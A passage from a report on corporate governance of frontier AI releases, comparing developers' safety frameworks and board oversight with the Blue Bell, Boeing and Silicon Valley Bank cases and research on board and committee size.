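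The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall under four headings of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A company could score 0% (no mention), 10% (a bare acknowledgement), 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% (exemplary) on each criterion. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The totals are weighted averages.

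Overall, companies scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic). On risk governance, the median score was 20%. Anthropic scored highest at 49%, followed by G42 at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. Google DeepMind scored 12%, and Cohere scored lowest at 7%.

A company that copied the best provision on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, which is 55 percentage points above the median and the widest gap under any heading. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap is so wide because board risk committees, risk officers and internal audit have a long history in other industries, so developers could adopt them now. Methods for measuring the risk of a frontier model, by contrast, may not exist yet. If Stelling and colleagues are right, the low governance scores reflect companies' choices more than technical limits.

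### Release rules without committees

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for defining how they make go or no-go decisions, and six of them reached 75%. Only xAI and Cohere did badly, with 10% each. Scores were much lower for the people and bodies that might make or check those decisions:

- Board risk committee: OpenAI and Naver scored 90% and Anthropic 25%. The other nine scored 10% or less.
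- Management risk committee: G42 scored 90% and Meta 25%. Almost all the others scored zero.
- Executive risk officer: Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Eight companies scored zero.
- Advisory committee: OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group. Meta and Naver followed with 25%.
- Internal audit: Microsoft scored 50%. Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored zero.

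A company can have a clear rule for releasing models but leave its executives to apply it to their own products. Stelling and colleagues concluded that chief executives mostly kept substantial discretion over release decisions, without enough challenge from the board.

OpenAI and Naver both scored 90% for a board committee, even though Naver's framework gives directors much more power. Its directors make release decisions, while OpenAI's framework lets its committee review them. Separate documents let OpenAI's committee halt a release, but the study did not grade them.

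Anthropic's score of 25% is based on its May 2025 policy, which provided for reports to the board but did not designate a risk committee. Anthropic has since disclosed that it has a risk committee, but it has dropped the rule on advance notice to the board, so a new assessment might raise one of its governance scores and lower another.

### The limits of grading documents

The study grades only what companies publish, so a developer scores well for detailed promises even if it breaks them, and badly for a short framework even if its internal procedures are careful. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. The grades also don't measure whether the processes described in a framework work, so a committee that never read its papers could earn as much credit as a diligent one.

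Some scores are open to dispute. The paper gives Amazon 10% for a management risk committee in one passage and zero in another. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's score against the framework's text.

Other rankings measure different things. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI placed Meta slightly ahead because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also covers technical research and transparency. In that index, Anthropic ranked first, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company's rank in such an index is weak evidence of whether its directors can stop a release.

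### Who decides at five large developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have all published new frameworks in 2026, after the versions that SaferAI graded. Amazon's current framework is the version that SaferAI graded.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If a model reaches one, staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that this risk is acceptable. An external release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees. The same rule applies to high-risk internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research or undermine human control.

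Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does not identify the governance function, which could be a committee, a group of managers or a single executive. Its new governance section has three sentences, which mention legal, compliance and safety reviews but no officer or board. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin". The unnamed decision-maker may consider whether rivals already offer similar capabilities with weaker safeguards. At Anthropic, executives who rely heavily on that argument need approval from the board and the trust.

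Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with an OpenAI document, is more specific. Staff send a recommendation, with test results from before and after the safeguards were applied, to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. The recommendation must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use the model securely. "The Executive Officers (or their delegates)" make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff prepared the recommendation in good faith, which makes them responsible for the quality of the preparation as well as the decision.

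Microsoft does not limit how far down the company these officers may delegate the decision. The framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, so directors could get information from someone other than the executives who approve releases, but it does not specify which reports they receive. The change log for the February 2026 version lists no change to who decides, so SaferAI's findings on that point probably still hold. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* adds that, before release, a central process checks whether teams have addressed the risks.

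Meta has changed more. An earlier version of its framework, the Frontier AI Framework, referred to unnamed "senior decision-makers" in a centralised review. Meta announced the replacement on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new framework, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level before safeguards. After reviewers have examined the remaining risk, one of the two can approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Naming these posts would probably raise Meta's governance score above the 15% it received in SaferAI's study.

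Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is inconsistent about who must approve a release. One section allows either the Chief AI Officer or the director to approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Under the first section, the director could clear a model alone. Under either section, the Chief AI Officer could approve a model over the objections of the director, who works under the Chief AI Officer. The same officials decide whether Meta publishes a model's weights, although the company could not reverse such a release.

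Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework. Reports will go to these same two officials and to an internal governance team, so a report about one of the officials would also go to that official. The board oversees "product and regulatory compliance". Directors with that task could ask whether staff had followed the rules, but the framework does not give them the task of judging whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Meta promises that its public report on each new frontier model will describe the internal process that led to the recommendation to release it, which may give outsiders a fuller account.

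Under Amazon's framework, the team that tests a model must report any result above a critical threshold to senior leadership, namely the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders approve the safeguards before release and review a second round of tests when deciding whether to release the model. The framework does not specify whether all three recipients must agree. The senior vice-president runs the team whose model is awaiting release, so the chief security officer and the lawyers are more independent. The framework's governance section does not mention the board.

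xAI (2026) has a firm rule but no named decision-maker. Its framework of 30 June allows the company to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the "systemic risks" acceptable, and makes tests a precondition for public release. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", but the framework leaves open whose judgement that is. It assigns "risk owners" to watch for incidents, without identifying them. The governance section promises only internal practices that meet the law, and reviews of whether staff follow the framework.

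| Developer | Who prepares | Who decides | What the board sees | Newer than the study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff, with a safety case at critical levels | An unnamed "governance function" | Not specified | Yes, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Staff, with a written recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | General oversight, with no listed reports | Yes, February 2026 |
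| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Product and regulatory compliance | Yes, April 2026 |
| Amazon | The testing team | Senior leadership | Not specified | No |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, June 2026 |

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are listed on Nasdaq, so each must have an audit committee of independent directors. None of their frameworks requires executives to send that committee every decision on a high-risk model. Their directors may receive reports on these decisions anyway, but the public cannot tell from the frameworks.

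### G42's management committee and Naver's board

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, assigns the governance of its models to a committee of managers called the Frontier AI Governance Board, which is not a board of directors. According to Stelling and colleagues, its members are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. This committee and G42's executive leadership committee both receive detailed results of capability tests at least every six months.

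None of the four members of G42's committee has a title that suggests responsibility for building or selling models, which distinguishes the committee from Amazon's list of recipients. As full-time staff, they can meet quickly and know the company's systems. But they are employees, and the Head of Responsible AI may well report to the Chief Responsible AI Officer, in which case those two might not judge independently. G42 partly compensates by committing to yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. Such an audit could reveal that the committee had skipped a review, but not necessarily that it had accepted too much risk.

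At Naver, a South Korean internet company, "the board (or the risk management committee)" makes the final decisions under the company's framework. Once a matter reaches the directors, executives therefore cannot treat their silence as consent, as they could if the directors only had the power to put a decision on hold. The arrangement also makes the directors clearly accountable for the outcome.

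Naver also has a risk management working group below board level, so directors' decisions depend on what staff report to them. Naver tests its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. These tests could give the board regular evidence, but Stelling and colleagues scored the company at only 10% for formal reporting to senior managers and the board.

Neither company is among the five that the study treats as leading frontier developers. The researchers acknowledge that companies outside this group may publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. A board that decides on a few models a year might struggle to keep up with the release schedule of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

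### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. One way to meet them is to follow the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the European Commission. Its drafters call the code "a voluntary tool" in a statement in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers may show compliance with the Act in other ways, and Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

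Signatories of the code "commit to adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" (quoted in METR, 2025). They may proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, a rule that xAI's framework copies closely. The code's eighth commitment requires signatories to define who manages systemic risk at every level of the organisation, give those people adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. Google DeepMind adopted this language when it wrote that it had allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization".

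The commitment divides the work into four tasks: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring those who own them, and giving independent assurance that the process works. This resembles the Three Lines Model, with the board above it. Under the code, a signatory is presumed to have met the oversight part if it assigns the task to a specific committee of the "management body in its supervisory function", such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. In a company with a single board, the quoted term means the directors in their role as overseers.

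The executive who supports and monitors risk management should not also run the business that creates the risk. Meta's Chief AI Officer may be a poor fit for that role if the job also includes building the models. The Director of Alignment and Risk would be a better fit, although reporting to the Chief AI Officer is a drawback.

The code thus comes close to requiring a board committee to oversee the process, but the committee does not have to approve each release. A signatory could satisfy the code with a committee that reviewed the company's procedures twice a year and never voted on a model.

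The Commission could enforce these parts of the AI Act from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model, and its "internal governance practices" for carrying out the framework. The law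 does not prescribe those practices.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits and tied penalties to the cost of computing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls its successor, SB 53, "very light-touch".

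SB 53 does give directors one regular source of information. Large developers must let certain safety staff anonymously report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law inside the company. The company must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. Meta's board could therefore receive a warning that would go only to managers under the company's framework. However, a quarterly report could arrive after the model had been released.

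California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Like that law, the amended act requires large developers to publish a framework and lets them design their own governance. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law.

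None of the three sets of rules requires a board to approve a release, and neither state requires a board committee. The two state laws let each developer decide how precisely to describe its own procedure, but a precise description carries legal risk. California could fine a developer that promised a committee vote before every high-risk release and then skipped one. It would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a commitment that refers only to "the appropriate governance function."

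## Board safety and risk committees at Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank

Delaware law requires directors to monitor the company's central risks, but it does not require them to vote on a dangerous product. Delaware courts have applied this duty in cases about contaminated ice cream and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Banks face a stricter rule and must have a risk committee, but Silicon Valley Bank had one and still collapsed in 2023.

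### The duty to monitor

The duty is named after a 1996 Delaware case about the company Caremark. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for getting information about the company's main risks, and must then pay attention to it. They can breach the duty by setting up no system at all, or by consciously ignoring the system or its warnings.

Either breach requires bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. In *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2021) repeats an old description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Zurn is a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company law disputes.

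A claim on these grounds belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders who want to sue must also show that a majority of the directors could not make that decision impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. When deciding this question, the court accepts the shareholders' specific allegations as true. The Delaware opinions on Blue Bell and Boeing were decided at this stage, so their accounts of events come from complaints and internal documents that have not been tested at trial.

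### Blue Bell

In April 2015 the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries recalled all its products because of an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Three people died. The company stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, describes how little the directors heard about the contamination. Inspectors found condensation dripping near food in 2009 and again in 2010. Listeria tests came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew about these results, but the board's minutes do not mention them. In September 2014, directors heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. They met on 19 February 2015, the day a swab at the Texas plant tested positive, but did not discuss listeria until six days later, after a limited recall had begun.

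A lower court had dismissed the case because it thought the shareholder was complaining that Blue Bell's controls had worked badly, not that it had none. Strine, then chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, and his colleagues reversed the dismissal. Blue Bell's managers had controls, but its board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside for the subject, and no rule requiring managers to send it safety reports. The court considered food safety a central concern for a company that made only ice cream.

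Directors have wide discretion over how they monitor risks, provided they try, so the decision does not require every company to have a safety committee. But directors cannot rely on managers' dealings with inspectors, because routine inspections are not designed to inform the board.

### Boeing before and between the crashes

Boeing's directors approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus model. They gave the chief executive, James McNerney, authority over the final specifications, production and delivery, without requiring him to come back to them. Three people who attended the meeting said that no director asked how the plane's larger engines would affect safety.

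The engines tended to tilt the plane's nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. The software relied on a single sensor that was prone to false readings. Boeing's analysts concluded that a failure could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed pilots would respond within four. Boeing gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a safety assessment in 2014 and did not update it after changing the software in 2016.

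None of the five committees on Boeing's board was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee covered risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. Mid-level managers handled employees' safety concerns through an internal Safety Review Board, which did not report to the directors. In the summer of 2018, an engineer and manager at the 737 factory wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. No employee complaint of this kind reached the board.

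The first crash gave the directors a warning that did not depend on internal reports. Zurn's 2021 opinion sets out what they heard and did next:

| Date | Event | The directors |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes, killing 189 people | The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first writes to them a week later and calls the fleet safe |
| Soon afterwards | The FAA estimates that, without a fix, MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing's own assessment agrees | Management does not brief them on this risk |
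| 12 November | The Wall Street Journal reports that Boeing withheld information about the software | Muilenburg tells them the claim is "categorically false" |
| 23 November | The board holds its first call about the crash | Attendance is optional and nobody takes minutes |
| 16–17 December | The board holds its regular meetings | They have five minutes for a legal memo that includes the crash |
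| 25 February 2019 | The general counsel gives a legal update | They postpone any investigation of their own until regulators have finished |
| 10 March | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people | They first discuss grounding the plane three days later, after the FAA has grounded it |

Muilenburg both ran the company and chaired its board, so the person with the most reason to defend the plane also controlled much of what the directors heard about it. OpenAI's directors depended on Sam Altman in a similar way in 2022 and 2023. But Boeing's directors had also seen the newspaper report and did not press Muilenburg about it.

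Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to continue on the grounds that they had set up no system for monitoring airplane safety and that they had ignored the warning from the first crash. She found evidence that they knew they had fallen short. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He recalled that every board meeting at Medtronic, where he and fellow director David Calhoun had both served on the board, began with product quality and safety. Calhoun later told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the plane, but both statements were false, according to the opinion.

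In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors stressed that Zurn had ruled on a partial record. But Boeing had already given the shareholders more than 44,100 documents, and she thought it reasonable to infer that the company would have included any that helped the directors. The two sides settled two months after her decision.

### The safety committee and the settlement

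Boeing's board set up a temporary committee on airplane policies and processes on 4 April 2019. The committee held 18 fact-finding sessions with experts, but its chair, Edmund Giambastiani, was the only director present at more than half of them. On 26 August the board followed the committee's recommendation and created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, which oversees safety from design to delivery, as well as certification and dealings with the FAA. A month later Boeing created a Product and Services Safety Organization, through which employees' complaints could reach the board for the first time.

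The shareholders' settlement, which the court approved in March 2022, made the committee part of a wider set of reforms. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to the following changes:

- Management must report regularly to the board and the safety committee.
- At least three directors must have knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety.
- Different people must serve as chief executive and chair of the board.

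The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received reports on manufacturing risks, recent incidents and employees' concerns. Managers aimed to tell directors about a significant incident within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable. Safety was also on the agenda of every full board meeting.

### The door plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) summarises the National Transportation Safety Board's findings. Workers at a Boeing factory had removed four bolts to repair defective rivets in a fuselage from the supplier Spirit AeroSystems, and had not put the bolts back. None of the workers had experience opening and closing door plugs. They closed the plug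 without a quality inspection and did not record that they had removed the bolts.

The directors reacted much faster than in 2018, when the board took 25 days to hold an optional call after the Lion Air crash. This time, the safety committee met within a day, held two more meetings the following week, and arranged an inspection of the factory for 18 January.

It is harder to judge what the committee had achieved before the accident. Its members knew that Boeing had many inexperienced workers, that Spirit was delivering defective parts and that repair work was increasing. They also knew that employees were certifying work as complete when it did not meet requirements. According to the 2023 compliance report, this problem had remained steady since 2021, and Boeing's efforts to reduce it had not yet brought "meaningful improvement".

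These reports may have influenced some decisions. In December 2022, Boeing postponed its target of 38 planes a month from the end of the year to mid-2023. In October 2023, the board authorised a $100 million investment in Spirit. But production targets continued to rise until the FAA blocked further increases after the accident. It is unclear from the evidence whether the committee asked for a slower schedule and was overruled, or accepted management's view that the risk was manageable.

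The directors may also have lacked the information most relevant to the accident. The FAA had taken many formal and informal actions since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removing parts. The directors' 2022 and 2023 compliance reports mentioned investigation letters and formal notices from the FAA, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what these were about. A committee can receive many reports and still miss a specific problem if staff report it only as part of a broad category.

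An FAA audit later identified 97 alleged breaches of the agency's requirements, and the safety board's final report in June 2025 described "systemic nonconformance issues". The Department of Justice also concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement it made to resolve a criminal charge over the MAX.

Zurn nevertheless dismissed the new claims against the directors on 13 August 2026. She described the reports they had received as at most "yellow flags", which management was already addressing. Many concerned ordinary business risks, and others had nothing to do with the accident. If every such report counted as an ignored warning, boards that asked for thorough reporting would face greater legal risk than boards that asked for little. Zurn found that the shareholders had not plausibly alleged bad faith, which does not establish that the committee had made Boeing's planes safer.

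### Silicon Valley Bank

Boeing's board created its safety committee by choice, but the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, as it stood in 2023, required bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. The committee had to meet at least quarterly, have an independent chair, and include someone with experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The company also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the committee and the chief executive.

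Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had more than $200 billion in assets, so it had to follow these rules. It had a risk committee, but for about eight months of 2022 it had no chief risk officer, while quickly rising interest rates were reducing the value of the bank's bonds. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, and regulators closed the bank on the 10th.

In its April review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called Silicon Valley Bank's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement." Senior executives had failed to manage basic interest rate risk and liquidity risk, which is the risk that a bank can't pay depositors when they want their money. The board had failed to oversee the executives and hold them accountable. The review also found that management had not given directors adequate information about the bank's risks.

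A vacancy at the head of the risk function makes both problems worse. The committee loses the person who should tell it what the executives have missed, and the risk staff lose a senior colleague who can take a warning to the directors. The committee can still meet and formally comply with much of the rule. It could ask a deputy to report to it directly until the company fills the post. AI developers that give one officer a central role in safety, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Officer, could face the same problem if that person left.

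The bank's supervisors did not make up for the board's failure. According to the review, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs and itself in bank failure* (2023), they did not appreciate how serious the "critical deficiencies" in the bank's governance and risk management were, so the bank kept good ratings. Directors would have been wrong to take comfort from those ratings. The Federal Reserve had a reason to emphasise the bank's mistakes because it was partly judging its own work, but its criticism of its own supervisors makes the review more credible. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (September 2023) recommended guidance requiring supervisors of large banks to assess future risks as well as financial indicators.

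### Three kinds of failure

These cases involve three different problems, and each needs its own remedy:

- No committee. At Blue Bell, and at Boeing until 2019, no group of directors had the task of asking about safety. A board can fix this quickly with a written mandate and regular time on its agenda.
- A committee without information. Silicon Valley Bank's directors did not get an adequate account of its risks. A committee in this position needs reports that executives cannot withhold, and direct contact with the staff who write them.
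- A committee whose warnings do not change decisions. Boeing's directors read for two years that a manufacturing problem was not improving, while the company still planned to build more planes. The remedy is to agree beforehand on a result that stops production, or a release, until the committee is satisfied.

The categories can overlap. Boeing's safety committee had plenty of general information but may have lacked the detail about removed parts, and its directors might have acted differently had they known. A company that treats this only as a problem of authority could give its committee a veto without the information it needs to decide when to use it.

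The Caremark duty gives directors a strong reason to set up a safety committee but a weaker one to make it effective. A court can see from the minutes that a board never discussed safety, but the duty does much less about a committee that reads its reports and accepts weak answers. Boeing's directors faced a serious claim after the 2018 and 2019 crashes and defeated a similar one after the door plug accident, largely because they had created a reporting system in the meantime.

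OpenAI and Anthropic have committees, so their main risks are the other two. The Hugging Face incident, in which staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack, raised the question of whether OpenAI's committee had the information it needed.

### How far the comparison with AI releases holds

Frontier AI developers face commercial pressure similar to what Boeing faced. Boeing chose to redesign an existing plane because it expected that to take six years, while a new plane could have taken ten and Airbus was already winning customers. AI companies also cite their rivals' progress as a reason they cannot wait.

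Both kinds of company can also benefit from presenting a new product as an update. Boeing kept the MAX close enough to the previous 737 that pilots could train on a tablet computer instead of in an expensive simulator. This gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software. The dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review was also about whether a product differed enough from its predecessor to require new checks. A committee can reduce the temptation to play down changes by deciding for itself which ones require a new assessment, and by asking whether the product has changed since the last assessment.

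Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank are weaker comparisons for AI developers when it comes to estimating risk. After one crash, the FAA could estimate how often the MAX would crash again, and a bank can calculate how much a rise in interest rates would cost it. AI developers have no similar record of catastrophes from which to estimate the chance that a model will cause one. Their committees have to rely more on capability tests and expert judgement, which makes it easier for executives to dispute a warning. Failures during testing are especially valuable because they are among the few real events that directors can examine.

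Regulators have much more power over planes and banks than over AI models. The FAA certifies an aircraft before airlines can fly it, and it grounded 171 planes soon after the door plug accident. The US government's examination of GPT-6 Astra before its release was voluntary. Even with its greater power, the FAA often let Boeing regulate itself, and it was the last major aviation regulator to ground the MAX in 2019. An AI company's directors would therefore be unwise to rely on a government review in place of their own.

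AI products are also released faster. Boeing made the first deliveries of the MAX in May 2017, almost six years after the board approved it. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Boeing's safety committee met about every six weeks on average, so a committee on that schedule might not have met at all in those 27 days.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually reverse a release more cheaply than Boeing could ground the MAX. The plane stayed out of service for 20 months, and Boeing estimated in 2020 that the crisis had cost it $20 billion before legal costs. Pausing access to a model for a week is more practical than grounding a fleet, so a committee with the power to do it has less reason to wait for certainty.

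Directors' legal duty may also be weaker for AI than for aviation. Delaware courts judge directors more strictly when a warning concerns a breach of the law rather than a business risk, and AI has far fewer binding safety rules than aviation. California's law reduces this difference in rules by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A director who learned that staff had skipped a test promised in the framework would have clearer notice of a possible legal breach than one who learned only that a model was hard to monitor, even if the monitoring problem was more dangerous.

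## Splitting preparation from approval on a large board

Boeing's board set up a safety committee after two fatal crashes, but its experience doesn't show how large such a committee should be, or whether it should make decisions itself or only prepare them for the other directors. Finance researchers have studied both questions across thousands of companies, but they measured profits and share prices, so their results apply only indirectly to releases of AI models. Simple arithmetic about votes and attention also helps answer these questions.

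### Board size and company value

Yermack (1996), in *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, compared 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Companies with larger boards had a lower Tobin's Q (roughly, market value divided by the cost of replacing the company's assets), even after he allowed for differences in size, industry, insiders' shareholdings and growth opportunities. His earlier working paper, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, covered 792 companies and found that Q fell with board size between four and ten directors, then levelled off, so a board that shrank from fourteen to twelve could expect little benefit.

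Complex companies may benefit from larger boards. In *Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008) found that company value rose with board size at companies that needed a lot of advice and fell at simpler ones. At companies that spent heavily on research, value also rose with the proportion of insiders on the board. Frontier AI developers are complex and do a lot of research, so these results give some support to a large board that includes insiders who know the technology.

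Board size also varies with the type of complexity a company faces, according to *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), in which three Notre Dame professors summarise their research. They counted 53 words associated with complexity in American companies' annual reports, giving over 75,000 yearly observations from 1995 to 2022. Companies whose reports contained many words about finance or lawsuits tended to have smaller boards, perhaps because such matters are specialised and confidential. Companies with complicated accounts, international business or organisational structures tended to have larger ones. A release decision has features of both groups, since the test results are technical and often secret but the consequences spread widely.

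Companies choose the size of their own boards, which weakens all three studies. A company in trouble might add directors, for instance, and the larger board would then be a result of its poor performance.

German law offers a better test. Since 1976 it has required at least 12 directors on the supervisory board of a company with 2,000 to 10,000 employees in Germany, and at least 16 above 10,000. In *Does Board Size Matter?* (2023), Jenter, Schmid and Urban compared companies just below and just above the 10,000-employee threshold between 1987 and 2016. Above it, the return on assets (profit as a share of assets) was 2 to 3 percentage points lower and Tobin's Q was about 0.20 lower. They found a similar fall in profits when they compared companies before and after the law took effect.

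This is the strongest evidence that size itself does harm, but the samples are small. The main comparison used 67 companies, and the one around 1976 used 38 companies above the threshold and 38 similar ones below it. Some managers might also have kept their workforce under 10,000 to avoid a larger board, although Jenter and colleagues found no sign of this. The German supervisory boards in the study differ from American boards because employees elect half their members. The smaller boards in the comparison typically had twelve directors, so the results are evidence against growing beyond twelve but do not show that twelve is too many.

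### What a board loses when work moves to committees

A large board can keep its range of experience and still work in small groups, but this has drawbacks. In *Death by Committee?*, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021) studied committees made up entirely of outside directors, who are not executives of the company. An earlier draft (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2016) describes a sample of more than 30,000 yearly observations of American companies from 1996 to 2010. The researchers used software to extract board and committee meeting counts from the statements that companies send to shareholders. By 2010, meetings of outsider-only committees accounted for 45% of board activity.

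Where these committees did more of the work, outside directors made worse investments when they bought their own company's shares, which suggests that they knew less about the company. Investors also reacted less favourably to the company's acquisitions. Committee meetings increased sharply around the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on audit committees. Adams and colleagues associate an increase of that size with a 2.49% fall in Tobin's Q. The fall was 0.45% when they measured the committees' stated responsibilities instead of their meetings, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

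One theory is that executives' roles on a committee affect what they choose to reveal. An executive who votes has a reason to share information, because it helps the committee reach a good decision. An executive who attends only as a guest can influence the outcome mainly by choosing what to tell the members. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee moved toward the second arrangement in 2024, when Sam Altman and five employees left it. Their departure made the committee more independent but, according to this theory, also gave executives a stronger reason to be selective about what they share.

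The 2016 draft describes a way to limit this loss. The full board could discuss a decision, but only committee members' votes would count. The committee members would then hear what the other directors know before voting.

BusinessThink's *Do board committees hinder decision-making?* attributes the harm to concentrating formal decision-making authority in committees of outsiders. If so, a committee that decides should do more harm than one that only recommends. Consistent with this, Vafeas and Vlittis (2019), in *Board executive committees, board decisions, and firm value*, found lower market values at companies with executive committees, which often have broad powers to act between board meetings. Scheef and Chen (2025), in *Is more always better?*, argue that adding board committees makes companies' strategies less distinctive and reduces the value they create.

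Committees can also bring knowledge to a board. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Upside of Finance Committees and Why Firms Create Them* (2021), companies tended to add financial experts to the board when they created a finance committee. A safety committee could likewise give a board a reason to recruit someone who understands model testing. The committee could be temporary, as at General Electric, where the board dissolved its finance committee after a year.

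None of these researchers measured safety decisions. A board that delays a dangerous product may reduce profits and market value, so it would look worse in such a study for doing its job. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would also fall on people outside the company, and the share price would reflect that harm only if investors expected the company to pay for it. The studies are better evidence of how directors share information and effort than of which board size is safest.

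### How many votes carry a decision

Delaware's default rules let a surprisingly small group decide. The figures below follow from the rule that a majority makes a quorum and a majority of those present carries a motion:

| Body | Quorum | Votes needed with a bare quorum | Votes needed with everyone present | Absences it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of twelve | 7 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Committee of five | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
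| Committee of four | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Committee of three | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Committee of two | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

On a board of twelve, four directors, a third of the board, can therefore approve a release, and on a committee of four, two can. A committee of four can function with no more absences than a committee of three, and its members can split evenly. On a committee of two, the size that KSL reported for Anthropic's safety and risk committee, one absence prevents any decision.

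Because the law requires a majority of the directors present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. An undecided director who abstains therefore makes a release harder if the motion is to approve it and easier if the motion is to hold it back.

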